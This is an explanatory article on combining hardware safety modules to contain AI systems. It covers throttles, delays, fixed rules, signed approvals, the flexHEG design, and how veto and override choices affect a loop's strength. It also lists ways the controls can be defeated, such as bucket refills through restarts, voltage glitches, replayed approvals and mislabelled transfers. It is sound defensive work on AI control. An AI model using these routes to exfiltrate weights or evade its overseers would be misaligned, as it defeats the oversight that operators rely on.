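# Combining hardware safety modules to contain AI: whether several are stronger than one

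## The modules, the loop and the question

AI containment means running an AI system behind barriers that stop it from affecting anything its operators have not authorised it to affect. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gave an early definition, which requires that the system not tamper with its surroundings without authorisation and that whatever the developers observe about it during testing stay trustworthy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Most barriers today are software, such as filters on what a model may output and permissions on what it may open. Hardware containment puts some of the barriers into chips, memory and network equipment, because a program that has taken over an operating system can switch off other programs but cannot rewire a circuit.

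Researchers have proposed several kinds of hardware barrier, usually one per paper. Anyone protecting a real server will probably want more than one, and will have to connect them. The connected set may not be stronger than its best single barrier, because connecting barriers can also let one disable another.

### Modules and detectors

A *module* is a hardware component that enforces one restriction on the contained system. Four kinds recur in the proposals.

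A *throttle* caps a rate, such as computation, memory traffic or outgoing data. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed throttles for the memory system of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. In their simulations, cutting a single memory resource to an eighth of its normal level lowered performance on AI workloads by up to 80 per cent. The reasoning behind a throttle on outgoing data is simpler. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, states that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever their method.

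A *delay* holds an action for a fixed time before it can take effect, as the time lock on a bank vault does. This gives somebody a chance to check the action and cancel it, but the delay prevents nothing by itself.

A *read-only invariant* is a rule or key fixed in hardware so that the contained system cannot change it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an example in Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip as the basis for its security checks, and at start-up the chip verifies the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that operates it.

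*Authentication* checks that a command comes from someone entitled to give it, usually by digital signature. The sender computes a code from the command and a secret key, and the receiver checks that code using the matching public key. If one signature seems insufficient, a designer can require a *quorum*, the minimum number of authorised people who must agree before the module accepts the command.

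None of these modules determines whether the contained system is misbehaving. That is the job of a *detector*, which may be a classifier reading the system's outputs, a counter with a threshold, or a person watching a screen. Ma and Forzani separate detection from enforcement. Their throttles would work with any detector, provided the path between detector and throttle is as well protected as the throttle itself, and a trigger from outside the chip must pass a cryptographic check. They leave the detection of misbehaviour to other researchers as an open problem. That division is reasonable, but it leaves out a lot, because a throttle that waits for a trigger can be no more reliable than the detector that sends it.

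Designers can avoid part of the difficulty with a *heartbeat*, a regular signal whose absence counts as a failure. Chip licences work like a slow heartbeat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that perform operations only while they hold a valid licence, so the authority can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. Ansari reports a variant from RAND, a US research organisation, in which an expired licence cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its performance.

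### The loop

A *governance loop* joins these parts into a cycle. Detectors observe the system, a person or program decides whether to intervene, modules restrict the system, and the operators then lift or keep the restriction.

Vetoes and overrides determine how the parts of a loop relate. A module has a *veto* if it can block an action whatever the other modules do. A module or person has an *override* if they can lift another module's restriction. Every practical loop needs at least one override, or the first false alarm would stop the server permanently. But whoever can steal an override's key, or persuade the key-holder to use it, can also lift the restriction.

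Reset is the least discussed step and is easy to get wrong. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test and to block any device access that would let the AI rewrite firmware. Otherwise, the operators might lift the restrictions from a machine the AI had already altered.

### An example loop

In an invented example, a server holds 1 TB of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. A human thief or the model itself could send the weights out over the network. A throttle caps the outgoing link at 10 MB/s, and a delay holds every large transfer for a fixed time. Read-only memory stores the rules (which destinations the server may contact, what counts as large, and whose keys are accepted). Lifting a restriction requires signed approval. A detector monitors traffic on the link.

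At the full capped rate, copying everything takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.

Over an uncapped link of 100 Gbit/s, the same copy would take 80 seconds, too little time for a human to interrupt the theft. Capping the link at 10 MB/s extends the copy to a little over a day but does not stop it, so the other parts have to do that in the time available. To stretch the copy to a year with the cap alone, the operators would have to lower it to about 32 kB/s, which would rule out a good deal of ordinary use.

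Suppose the copying starts at midnight. If the weights are sent as one file, the delay holds it and staff find it in the morning. If they are sent in thousands of pieces, each below the size limit, the delay never applies, and the detector has to detect that the link has run at its maximum for hours. If it does, the trigger drops the cap to zero, and the link stays shut until someone with the right key signs for its release.

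The real design closest to the example loop is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for Security Level 5, which is meant to protect against the most capable state attackers. The draft places the weights in an isolated network zone and puts a hardware-enforced cap on everything that leaves it. The cap would be low enough to make stealing the weights infeasible on any acceptable time scale, even if nobody detected the attempt. Large transfers leave on encrypted physical media, whereas the example loop holds them. The draft also allows only signed code inside the zone and requires two people to authorise critical operations on the protected models.

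Thiergart and colleagues say the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* is relevant because text compresses very well and weights generally do not. A server whose legitimate output is mostly text could therefore have a tighter cap than its raw traffic suggests.

### Layers and interlocks

Engineers combine protections in two quite different ways, and discussions of AI safeguards often blur them.

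*Defence in depth* uses several layers of protection that each work independently. A nuclear plant, for example, has measures to prevent fires, equipment to detect and extinguish them, and means of shutting the reactor down safely if a fire burns anyway. The extinguishers work even if prevention has failed. An *interlock* makes the action of one part depend on the state of another. For example, a press cannot start until its guard is closed.

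The cap in the SL5 draft is a layer. It applies at all times, even when detection fails, which is why Thiergart and colleagues rely on it. The GPU throttles that Ma and Forzani simulated are closer to an interlock, because they do nothing until an authenticated trigger arrives. The example loop mixes the two. Its 10 MB/s cap applies regardless of everything else, but releasing a held transfer depends on the signature check, and closing the link depends on the detector.

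If several layers guard the same path, an attacker or a fault has to get past all of them, whereas in a chain of interlocked parts, one broken part can be enough to defeat the protection. Interlocks are still useful because they allow a restriction to stay mild most of the time and become severe when needed, and they can enforce an order of events, such as review before release. However, a failure in one part can spread to others. For example, a faulty switch that signals that a press's guard is closed will let the press start with the guard open.

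Layers add little to one another when they rest on the same assumption. Ma and Forzani tabulate AI safeguards by the assumptions behind them. Alignment training and output filters depend on the model complying, and access controls depend on humans overseeing its actions. Export controls are based on the assumption that the threat is an unauthorised user, and shutting down a whole chip on the assumption that the threat is certain and severe. On this view, a second filter adds little to the first if both depend on a compliant model.

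Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a related point about models that anyone can download. He matches five threats against hardware, software, institutional and legal measures and concludes that none of the four covers every threat. For example, his table lists no software measure against sanctions evasion. Both tables are conceptual. They show where layers could complement one another, but neither author has measured how much protection a second layer adds.

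### What "stronger" could mean

The fair comparison for a loop is its own best module, running alone and maintained with the same care, because almost any design would look good compared with no protection at all. Saying that the loop is "stronger" than that module can mean three separate claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

One claim is that adding modules makes the loop fail less often by accident. The usual measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a module does not act when it is needed. More modules should lower that probability for the whole loop. When it falls less than hoped, the usual reason is *common-cause failure*, in which several modules fail from one shared cause, such as the failure of a power supply that feeds both the throttle and the delay.

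How a module breaks also matters. A module that *fails closed* blocks everything when broken, and one that *fails open* lets everything through. If every module fails closed, each extra one adds another source of *false trips*, restrictions that stop the server when nothing is wrong. People with work to do will not tolerate these indefinitely. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) worried that a container might be usable only up to a point, after which a researcher would break something critical to security to get round a limitation.

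A different claim is that the loop forces an adversary to spend more money, skill or time, or to run a greater risk of discovery. Accident statistics are of little use in judging this claim, because two identical throttles would rarely break down on the same day, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one has found it in both. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every network link between facilities.

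The last claim is that the loop limits the harm when it fails. Babcock and colleagues called this graceful degradation and listed it among the seven main subproblems of containment. In the example loop, if the detector misses a theft for six hours, the cap limits the loss to 216 GB, a little over a fifth of the weights. Without the cap, the thief would have all of them within two minutes.

One of the claims can easily be true while another is false. A second identical throttle helps against breakdowns but hardly at all against an intelligent attacker. Lowering the cap reduces the harm from a failure but doesn't make failures rarer.

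### From software layers to hardware

The idea of layering AI containment goes back at least to 2016, when Babcock and colleagues reviewed the tools of the time: safer programming languages, sandboxes that limit what a program can access, virtual machines, and physical disconnection from networks. They judged that none was enough alone and proposed overlapping layers, arranged so that an AI could attack an outer layer only after breaking the ones inside it. If it broke one layer, intrusion detection would let the developers shut the system down before it broke the next. The governance loop follows the same reasoning, with layers to delay the AI and a detector to allow a response before it gets through.

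They also warned that an AI that gains control through its own outputs can skip several layers at once, so the container has fewer effective layers than appear on a diagram. In the 2017 follow-up, Babcock and colleagues added that the mechanisms should be dissimilar. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had been found to have critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and they expected many more to emerge.

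Those papers dealt mainly with software. Much of the hardware work from 2024 to 2026 grew out of interest in how governments and companies could control who uses advanced chips and for what. A workshop in August 2024 led to the report by O'Gara and colleagues, which covers licences, proof of a chip's location and checks on how chips are connected. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an auditable processor that checks compliance from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip.

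In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) returned to treating the AI itself as the adversary and proposed a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) designed together with the hardware beneath it. Ma and Forzani also treat the AI as the adversary, and they object that earlier governance mechanisms guard against a person who should not have the chip, when the danger may be the model running on it. Evidence that a mechanism withstands physical tampering by a smuggler therefore does not show that it withstands a model with full access to the host machine, or vice versa. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a form of insider threat, but even their SL5 draft postpones measures specific to such models to later versions.

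### What exists at the end of 2026

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The enforcement measures in the top tier are all administrative: cloud providers refusing customers, export controls, and reporting rules. Off-switches built into chips are two tiers lower, among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. These are one author's ratings, based on published work, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

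*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the AI developer Anthropic limits outgoing data, but this account is second-hand and does not specify how much of the limit is enforced in hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration, on H100 chips, of a location check based on how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server.

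| Part | State | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Fused keys and signed firmware on GPUs | Sold | Built for cloud security; no protection of the GPU's own operation from physical attack (Ansari) |
| Limit on data leaving a developer's systems | In use | Second-hand report about one company |
| Location check by signal delay | Demonstrated | Helps to trace chips, does not restrain a model (Transformer) |
| Throttles in GPU memory | Simulated | Modelled on an older chip, Nvidia's A100 (Ma and Forzani) |
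| Hardware cap around model weights | Draft standard | Version 0.1, March 2026 (Thiergart and colleagues) |
| Chip off-switches, guarantee processors | Proposed | Years of development still needed (Ansari) |
| Quorum of several parties to start a training run | Speculative | No prototype (Ansari) |

Legislation may change some of this. In late July 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* described it in October as one of several bills that could still be months from the president's signature. The Chip Security Act, which calls for location tracking of advanced chips, is further along. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress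 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

Chips on general sale usually have no kill switch, as Sharma noted in *'Kill switch'* in November. He found no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled deployed chips over an export violation.

No one seems to have publicly described building a loop that joins all four kinds of module around an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that emergency shutdown systems are, by contrast, widespread and standardised in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when hazardous conditions arise. Most of the measured evidence on how combined safety devices behave comes from such plants, where the hazard does not try to escape as an AI system might.

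## Specify what each module can stop

Whether a loop is stronger than its best module depends on what each module does alone, which is hard to tell from its name. A "bandwidth limiter" may be a circuit between the server and the network cable, or only a setting in the server's operating system. A usable specification lists the harm the module blocks, the harm it cannot block, what it relies on, and how it can break.

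Sudhakar (2026), in *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems*, supplies most of these for an AI that controls machinery. A vision model classifies what is in front of a camera, and a separate circuit turns the classification into one of a few actions that the manufacturer wired in. On a production line these might be pass, reject, call a human and halt the line. If O is the set of wired-in actions, the claim is that for any camera image and any state of the model,

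output ∈ O.

The circuit blocks every action outside O, even if an attacker has rewritten the model. It cannot block a wrong choice inside O, so if the model mistakes a good part for a faulty one, the line still rejects the part. This protection depends on a working circuit, an uncorrupted connection from the model, and motor drivers that respond correctly. Little is known about how it can fail, because Sudhakar leaves the analysis of faults for later and has not built a prototype. The circuit is also an FPGA, a chip whose logic the builder configures after manufacture. Someone with access can reconfigure many FPGAs, so "wired in" may only mean fixed until the next reconfiguration.

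The list of harms a module cannot block is the easiest entry to omit, but it matters most to someone combining modules, because another module has to block those harms. The entry for what a module relies on should be specific enough to compare between modules. "Power" is too vague, but if two modules both list "supply B", the designer can see from the specifications that they have a common cause of failure.

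### Throttles

Most throttles on data use a *token bucket*. A counter holds credits, and a clock adds new ones at a fixed rate until the counter reaches its maximum. Each transfer spends credits, in the simplest version one per packet and in the example loop one per byte. A transfer that finds too few credits has to wait. If r is the rate and b the maximum, the most that can leave in a time t is

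b + r × t.

The bucket's maximum matters as well as the rate, because two devices sold as 10 MB/s throttles can let out very different amounts at once. At the example loop's 10 MB/s, with a bucket that holds 100 MB, copying the 1 TB of weights takes at least 99,990 seconds, ten seconds less than with no bucket. A 100 GB bucket fills in three quiet hours, and a thief who waits for that can then copy the first tenth of the weights over the 100 Gbit/s link in 8 seconds.

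Restarts are another weak point. If the 100 GB bucket starts full whenever the module powers up, and a restart takes five minutes, nine restarts are enough to get all the weights out in under an hour. The bucket should start empty, or its count should survive a loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues describe *monotonic counters*, which can only go up and which keep their value when the chip is off. An attacker may try to cut the power just before the counter saves, but a small capacitor can store enough energy for one last save. The counter then doesn't have to write to memory at every step, which would wear the memory out. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that the counters already in AI chips are unsuitable because the user can reset them.

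A throttle blocks harms that need a lot of data or computation in a short time. It doesn't block small or slow harms, and a link limited to 10 MB/s can carry 315 TB in a year. A byte counter also doesn't count information that a sender hides in the timing of packets. The throttle relies on its clock and on being the only way out, so a forgotten maintenance port makes it useless. If the counter sticks at its maximum, the throttle fails open, and if it sticks at zero, the throttle fails closed.

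Throttles on computation need the same four entries for each resource they cap. Ma and Forzani simulated limits on capacity, bandwidth, latency and clock speed in several parts of a GPU, and "slows the GPU" would not adequately specify any of these limits.

### Delays

A delay module copies a transfer into its own memory, starts a timer, and forwards the data only if nobody cancels the transfer before the timer runs out. The contained system must not be able to set that timer. If the module takes the time from the server, whoever controls the server can move the clock forward and end the hold at once. The module therefore needs its own oscillator and counter.

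O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker might speed up or slow down even a separate clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. They suggest sensors that trigger a protective response when readings look abnormal. A clock running 10 per cent fast shortens a 24-hour hold to just under 22 hours, which is probably tolerable. A fast clock ends a hold too early, while a slow one keeps an expired chip licence valid, so if a delay and a licence check share a clock, the designer can't make it err on the safe side for both.

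The module's memory also limits how much it can hold, since a 1 TB file takes 1 TB of storage. When the memory is full, the module must either refuse new transfers or let them pass unheld. Refusing is safer, but it lets anyone who can queue junk data stop the server's legitimate work. After a power cut, the module should restart the hold from the beginning.

A delay blocks only harm that somebody would recognise and cancel in time.

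### Rules fixed in hardware

There are three common ways to make a rule read-only, and they differ in how permanent the result is.

In *mask ROM*, the manufacturer builds the contents into the chip with the same masks that define its circuits. Every chip made from those masks has the same contents, which no software can alter. Mask ROM therefore suits a rule that applies to every device, but it cannot hold a key unique to each one. Correcting a mistake means making new masks and replacing the chips.

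*One-time fuses* let the manufacturer write to each chip separately. Each bit is a tiny link that a strong current burns through permanently. Antifuses start disconnected, and a high voltage joins them. An intact fuse can still be burnt later, so someone with access to the programming circuit might turn "deny" into "allow" by burning one more bit. Designers can choose a code in which extra burns only tighten the rule, or burn a final fuse that disables the programming circuit. O'Gara and colleagues propose using fuses as a counter that can't be reset, burning one for each licence used.

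A *locked memory map* is a table of the addresses that each program may read, write or run. Start-up code fills in the table and sets a lock, and the hardware then blocks changes until the next restart. The table is much easier to revise than a fuse, but its protection depends on the code that runs before the lock is set. An attacker who can force a restart and run their own code before then can write a different table.

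Nobody can patch a flaw in fixed code. This was one reason why Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, gave up part of their original plan. They had wanted rules that would limit all later rules, so that, for example, no update could add a backdoor. Such rules need a bottom layer of firmware that no one can update. The team concluded that this was probably infeasible in early versions, because the firmware would have to be right the first time and somebody would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to check.

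The usual compromise is signed firmware, in which only a public key and the code that checks signatures are permanent. The chip also stores a minimum version number, so an attacker can't reinstall an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw. Most mistakes can then be fixed, but whoever holds the signing key can also change most of the rules, because those rules are now protected by authentication instead of being read-only.

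Fixed rules also tend to judge one action at a time. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone extracts data by combining individually authorised operations, and say current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. Sudhakar's circuit has the same gap, because a harmful sequence can consist entirely of permitted actions.

### Authentication

A signature proves that someone with the right key approved a command, but not that they approved it today. The example loop therefore needs an exchange like this before it releases a held file:

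1. The module generates a random number, called a challenge. It sends this to the key-holder with a description of the file and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents.
2. The key-holder checks the description and signs the challenge, the hash and the command together.
3. The module verifies the signature, compares the challenge and the hash with its own copies, releases the file and discards the challenge.

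In a *replay*, an attacker records Monday's approval and sends it again on Thursday. The signature is still genuine, but the module rejects it because it covers Monday's challenge, not Thursday's. Without the hash, the attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then swap in the weights.

Some isolated equipment can't hold a two-way exchange, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest using sequence numbers for licences instead. Each licence carries a number, which the chip compares with a monotonic counter to catch attempts to use a licence twice or out of order.

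Authentication blocks forged, altered and replayed commands, but not commands signed with a stolen key or by a person who was misled. O'Gara and colleagues point out more generally that a secure cryptographic chip can process its input correctly and still give a worthless result if the input was corrupt. In the example loop, if the contained server writes the description on the key-holder's screen, it can label the weights as a log file, and the key-holder may approve them.

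An attacker can also defeat the signature check itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, describes a common attack in which the attacker replaces the signed firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check then passes. Repeating the check several times makes the attack easier to catch. If the key is lost, by contrast, nobody can release anything.

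### flexHEG

Petrie and Aarne's own proposal joins most of these parts in one device, which they call a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. It began with a memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which required that there be no workable way to bypass the device's check without permanently destroying the chip, and that the people who set the rules be able to change them without new hardware. The memo aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. When Petrie and Aarne published the technical design in April 2025, they cited one existing prototype, which measured power use.

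The adversary they consider is mostly a company or state that owns the chips and wants to break a rule about their use, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

The *guarantee processor* is a small computer next to the accelerator (the AI chip). It observes what the accelerator does, checks it against the rules, and signs a certificate if the work complied. The owner can show the certificate to others without revealing the model. If the rules call for enforcement, the guarantee processor can also stop the accelerator. It can check the work by recomputing a random sample instead of repeating all of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough processing power to check one of the 192 computing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. They want its design to be open, so that parties who distrust the manufacturer can inspect it. Another option is to buy three processors from different manufacturers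 and have them vote, although Petrie and Aarne concede in a footnote that this may increase the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the chip.

Petrie and Aarne use *Interlock* to mean a component on the path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. It handles the real data and can hold it back, whereas an attacker may be able to feed false readings to a monitor beside the path. The computing overhead depends on how close the component sits to the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB/s with its memory, 900 GB/s with neighbouring GPUs and 128 GB/s with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3 per cent for traffic with neighbouring GPUs and 0.5 per cent for traffic with the wider network.

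Petrie and Aarne favour putting the module in the network card, partly because data centre operators can already replace that card with one from another maker. But traffic between GPUs inside the same server can bypass the network card. The card could compensate by reading the accelerator's memory, though they acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify those readings.

Their worked example is a cap on the number of operations that go into training a model. Each Interlock gives its accelerator an identity and an operation count that starts at zero. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its Interlock puts a list of identities and counts in front of the data. The receiving Interlock merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each identity. Adding up the counts gives the number of operations that could have contributed to the result. A single running total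 would count some operations twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, A would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list takes up only about 30 MB.

However, a developer could stop at the cap, export the half-trained model and bring it back as outside data with the count at zero. The counter cannot block this, so Petrie and Aarne would add either an auditor who confirms where the data came from or a delay before outside data can be used. If the cap is 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

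The *secure enclosure* surrounds all of this. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and the misuse does not have to stop at once. A tamper-responsive one acts by itself. For example, it may have a fine conductor running through its walls whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills into them. The enclosure can then erase the keys or destroy the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it, setting off antifuses throughout the chip or igniting a thin layer of nanothermite. The 2024 memo includes a version in which a powered circuit holds back the ignition, so cutting the power destroys the chip.

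Attackers could target such a mechanism, so Petrie and colleagues would keep it completely separate from the guarantee processor to prevent anyone from setting it off remotely. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

The *update rule* determines who can change the guarantees. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the new firmware and checks each signature against a list of authorised signers. It ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list, and accepts the update once k of the n signers have approved it. A change to the whole system could require more signatures than a change to one setting. An update can alter the rule for later updates, so the k signers who approve it may be able to remove the others.

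Owners could refuse to install an update they disliked. Petrie and Aarne would therefore make chips depend on licences that expire and specify a minimum firmware version. With three-month licences, an owner could keep using old rules for up to three months. They also discuss a minimal mode that runs the accelerator at reduced speed and that no authority can revoke. It would protect owners from excessive restrictions, but fixing a flaw in it would require the owners' cooperation.

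Even the whole device cannot stop some harms. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for vulnerabilities. The computation is the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them, so flexHEG hardware cannot distinguish the two uses.

### Security against everyday use

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, several of which conflict. The goals include resistance to physical attack, infrequent false positives, little effect on reliability, and low added cost.

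Maintenance is probably the hardest conflict, because an enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it, but AI chips break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Large enclosures are quicker to design and can hold spare chips, but they are more likely to contain a broken chip. An attacker who gets into a large enclosure also reaches every chip inside it.

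False positives matter more as the response becomes more severe. Suppose tamper sensors give one false alarm per thousand accelerators per year. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would then have 100 unnecessary inspections a year if the enclosure only reports tampering, or 100 destroyed accelerators if it destroys the chip. With the memo's power-failure mechanism, every flat battery would cause another false alarm. Stricter automatic workload checks also flag more innocent work, and a developer may not want to reveal the work to show that it was innocent.

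As a rough guide to burden, Petrie and Aarne would count an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent as significant in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations demand the device, and 20 per cent if it has high-level support. If computing power translates roughly into cost, encrypting traffic between GPUs would exceed the ordinary limit, and encrypting memory traffic would be acceptable only with high-level support.

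Their roadmap starts with a tamper-evident enclosure and a network-card Interlock, and gives tamper resistance a lower priority. They aim to be ready by 2027, whereas Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with everything built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. The early version would leave evidence for an inspector but would not disable a chip after somebody opened the enclosure. That may be adequate for checking a treaty, but if a server's weights could be copied out in a day, the next inspection would come too late to prevent the loss.

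### The example loop's specification

The example loop is much simpler than flexHEG. This version releases a held transfer only after the timer has run out and a key-holder has signed for it.

| Module | Blocks | Cannot block | Relies on | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle (10 MB/s) | Copying the weights within minutes | Slow copying; short harmful messages | Being the only way out; its own clock; the detector, for a complete stop | Counter stuck at maximum (open) or zero (closed); bucket refilled by restarts |
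| Delay on large transfers | A large file leaving before anyone has looked | Pieces below the size limit; files nobody checks | Its own timer and memory; the size limit in the fixed rules; staff | Fast clock; full memory; hold lost in a power cut |
| Read-only rules | Traffic to unlisted destinations; changes to the rules by the server | Harm through listed destinations; mistakes in the rules | Correct rules at the outset; circuits that apply them | Writable memory left unlocked; a flaw that nobody can patch |
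| Signed approval | Forged, altered or replayed releases | Approvals from a stolen key or a misled key-holder | Secrecy of the key; good random numbers; the list of accepted keys in the fixed rules | Voltage glitch during the check; repeated challenge; lost key (closed) |

The designer should also sort the table by harm, because an attacker needs only one harm that the modules don't block. The rows show that each of the four modules blocks something serious, which makes the design look strong even if other harms get through.

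| Harm | Modules that block or slow it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights sent as one file to a listed destination | Throttle; delay with its signature check | 2 |
| Weights sent in small pieces to a listed destination | Throttle | 1 |
| Short message to an unlisted destination | Read-only rules | 1 |
| Server adds a destination to the list | Read-only rules | 1 |
| Forged or replayed release | Signed approval | 1 |
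| Short harmful message to a listed destination | None | 0 |
| Someone carries out the disks | None | 0 |

The last column gives the *depth* of protection against each harm. *Coverage* is the number of harms with a depth of at least one, here five out of seven. A throttle and a delay alone would cover only the first two rows. Adding the read-only rules and signed approval raises coverage from two to five but does not change the depth in those first two rows. Modules that stop different harms increase coverage without adding depth, so having four modules does not mean having four layers of protection against any one harm.

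The loop also adds less coverage than it appears to. Two of the harms, forging a release and adding to the list, are possible only because the loop has a release command and a list, so a module that blocks either one is partly fixing a problem the design introduced. Compared with a fixed throttle alone, the whole loop covers only one more harm that it didn't create, the short message to an unlisted destination, and adds a further layer of protection against one other.

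Even the depth of two needs checking against the entries on reliance. It's good that the throttle and the delay have separate clocks. But if one key can both raise the cap and release a held file, a thief with that key faces only the timer, and not even that if the key can also shorten it. The throttle also holds off a theft for only 28 hours.

The table shows where another module would help most. To add a layer of defense against theft in small pieces, the designer could install a second token bucket with a much lower average rate, say 50 GB a day. Copying the weights would then take about 20 days even if the detector never responded. The second bucket should be a separate device on the same link, since a second counter inside the first throttle would share its clock, power supply and any design flaws. A locked, tamper-evident rack would give some protection against disk theft.

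Another throttle would not help against short harmful messages to listed destinations, because their size and address are acceptable. Outputs can also do damage when no single message is harmful. Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect because an adversary could use them to train an imitation of the model, which is called distillation. None of the four modules examines what a message means, so the row for short harmful messages stays at zero unless the operators add a detector that reads the content or stop sending such output.

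## Decide which modules can veto and which can override

The harm table lists two modules, the throttle and the delay, that guard against weights being sent as one file. Whether two are stronger than one depends on how the designer connects them. If each can stop the file regardless of the other, the pair is at least as strong as the stronger one. But if someone holds a key that lifts the throttle, the throttle and key together may be weaker than the throttle alone.

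### When an extra module cannot hurt

Take one harm, such as the weights leaving over the network, and imagine every circumstance in which someone might attempt it: which parts are faulty, which keys the thief holds, how the thief splits the file. For each module, let F be the set of circumstances in which that module fails to stop the harm. If every module can veto, the harm gets through only in a circumstance that defeats all of them:

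F(loop) = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ.

An overlap can't be larger than any of the sets that form it. The loop therefore fails no more often than its strongest module.

This holds even if the modules do not fail independently, but it does not guarantee any improvement. Suppose the throttle fails in 0.1 per cent of circumstances and the delay in 2 per cent. If the delay fails whenever the throttle does, the pair also fails in 0.1 per cent, so the delay adds nothing. If their failures never coincide, the pair never fails. If their failures are independent, the pair fails in 0.002 per cent, a fiftieth of the throttle's rate alone. Modules in separate boxes do not necessarily fail independently.

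The argument needs three premises:

- No path avoids a module, as a forgotten maintenance port would avoid the throttle.
- No module weakens another. F₁ must not grow when the designer adds module 2.
- No module or person can override another module.

When several modules can veto, their false trips also accumulate. If the throttle wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate transfers and the delay 3 per cent, together they wrongly block between 3 and 4 per cent.

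Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply much the same reasoning to countries that distrust each other. Two rival blocs would each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too, so even countries outside both blocs could trust the device, as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. Aarne and Petrie think that raising the security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent would not make the idea unworkable.

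The two processors still share some failures. Both would follow any mistake in the common specification. Both would also depend on the mechanism that compares their outputs, which has to sit inside an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc, so that an attacker has to open all of them.

### What an override does

An override adds to a failure set instead of cutting it down. Suppose a throttle fails in 0.1 per cent of cases and a thief has the key that can lift it in 1 per cent, independently. The weights get out if either happens, and the probability of that is

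1 − (0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.011.

That is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times worse than the throttle alone. Buying a better throttle would hardly help, since even a perfect one would leave the key's 1 per cent.

Suppose we add a delay that is just as reliable and also has a key. If the keys are separate and everything is independent, the chance that both modules fail or lose their keys is 0.011 × 0.011, or about 0.012 per cent. If one key lifts both modules, the second module lowers the failure rate only from 1.1 per cent to about 1.0 per cent.

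The same signature check can be a veto or an override, depending on a single logic gate. The example loop releases a held file if the timer has run out *and* a key-holder has signed. If a designer lets a signature release the file early, the rule becomes "timer *or* signature". Suppose that 5 per cent of the time staff fail to catch a stolen file before the timer runs out, and that 1 per cent of the time the thief obtains a valid signature. The file then gets out in about 6 per cent of attempts with "or", compared with 0.05 per cent with "and", which is more than a hundred times as often.

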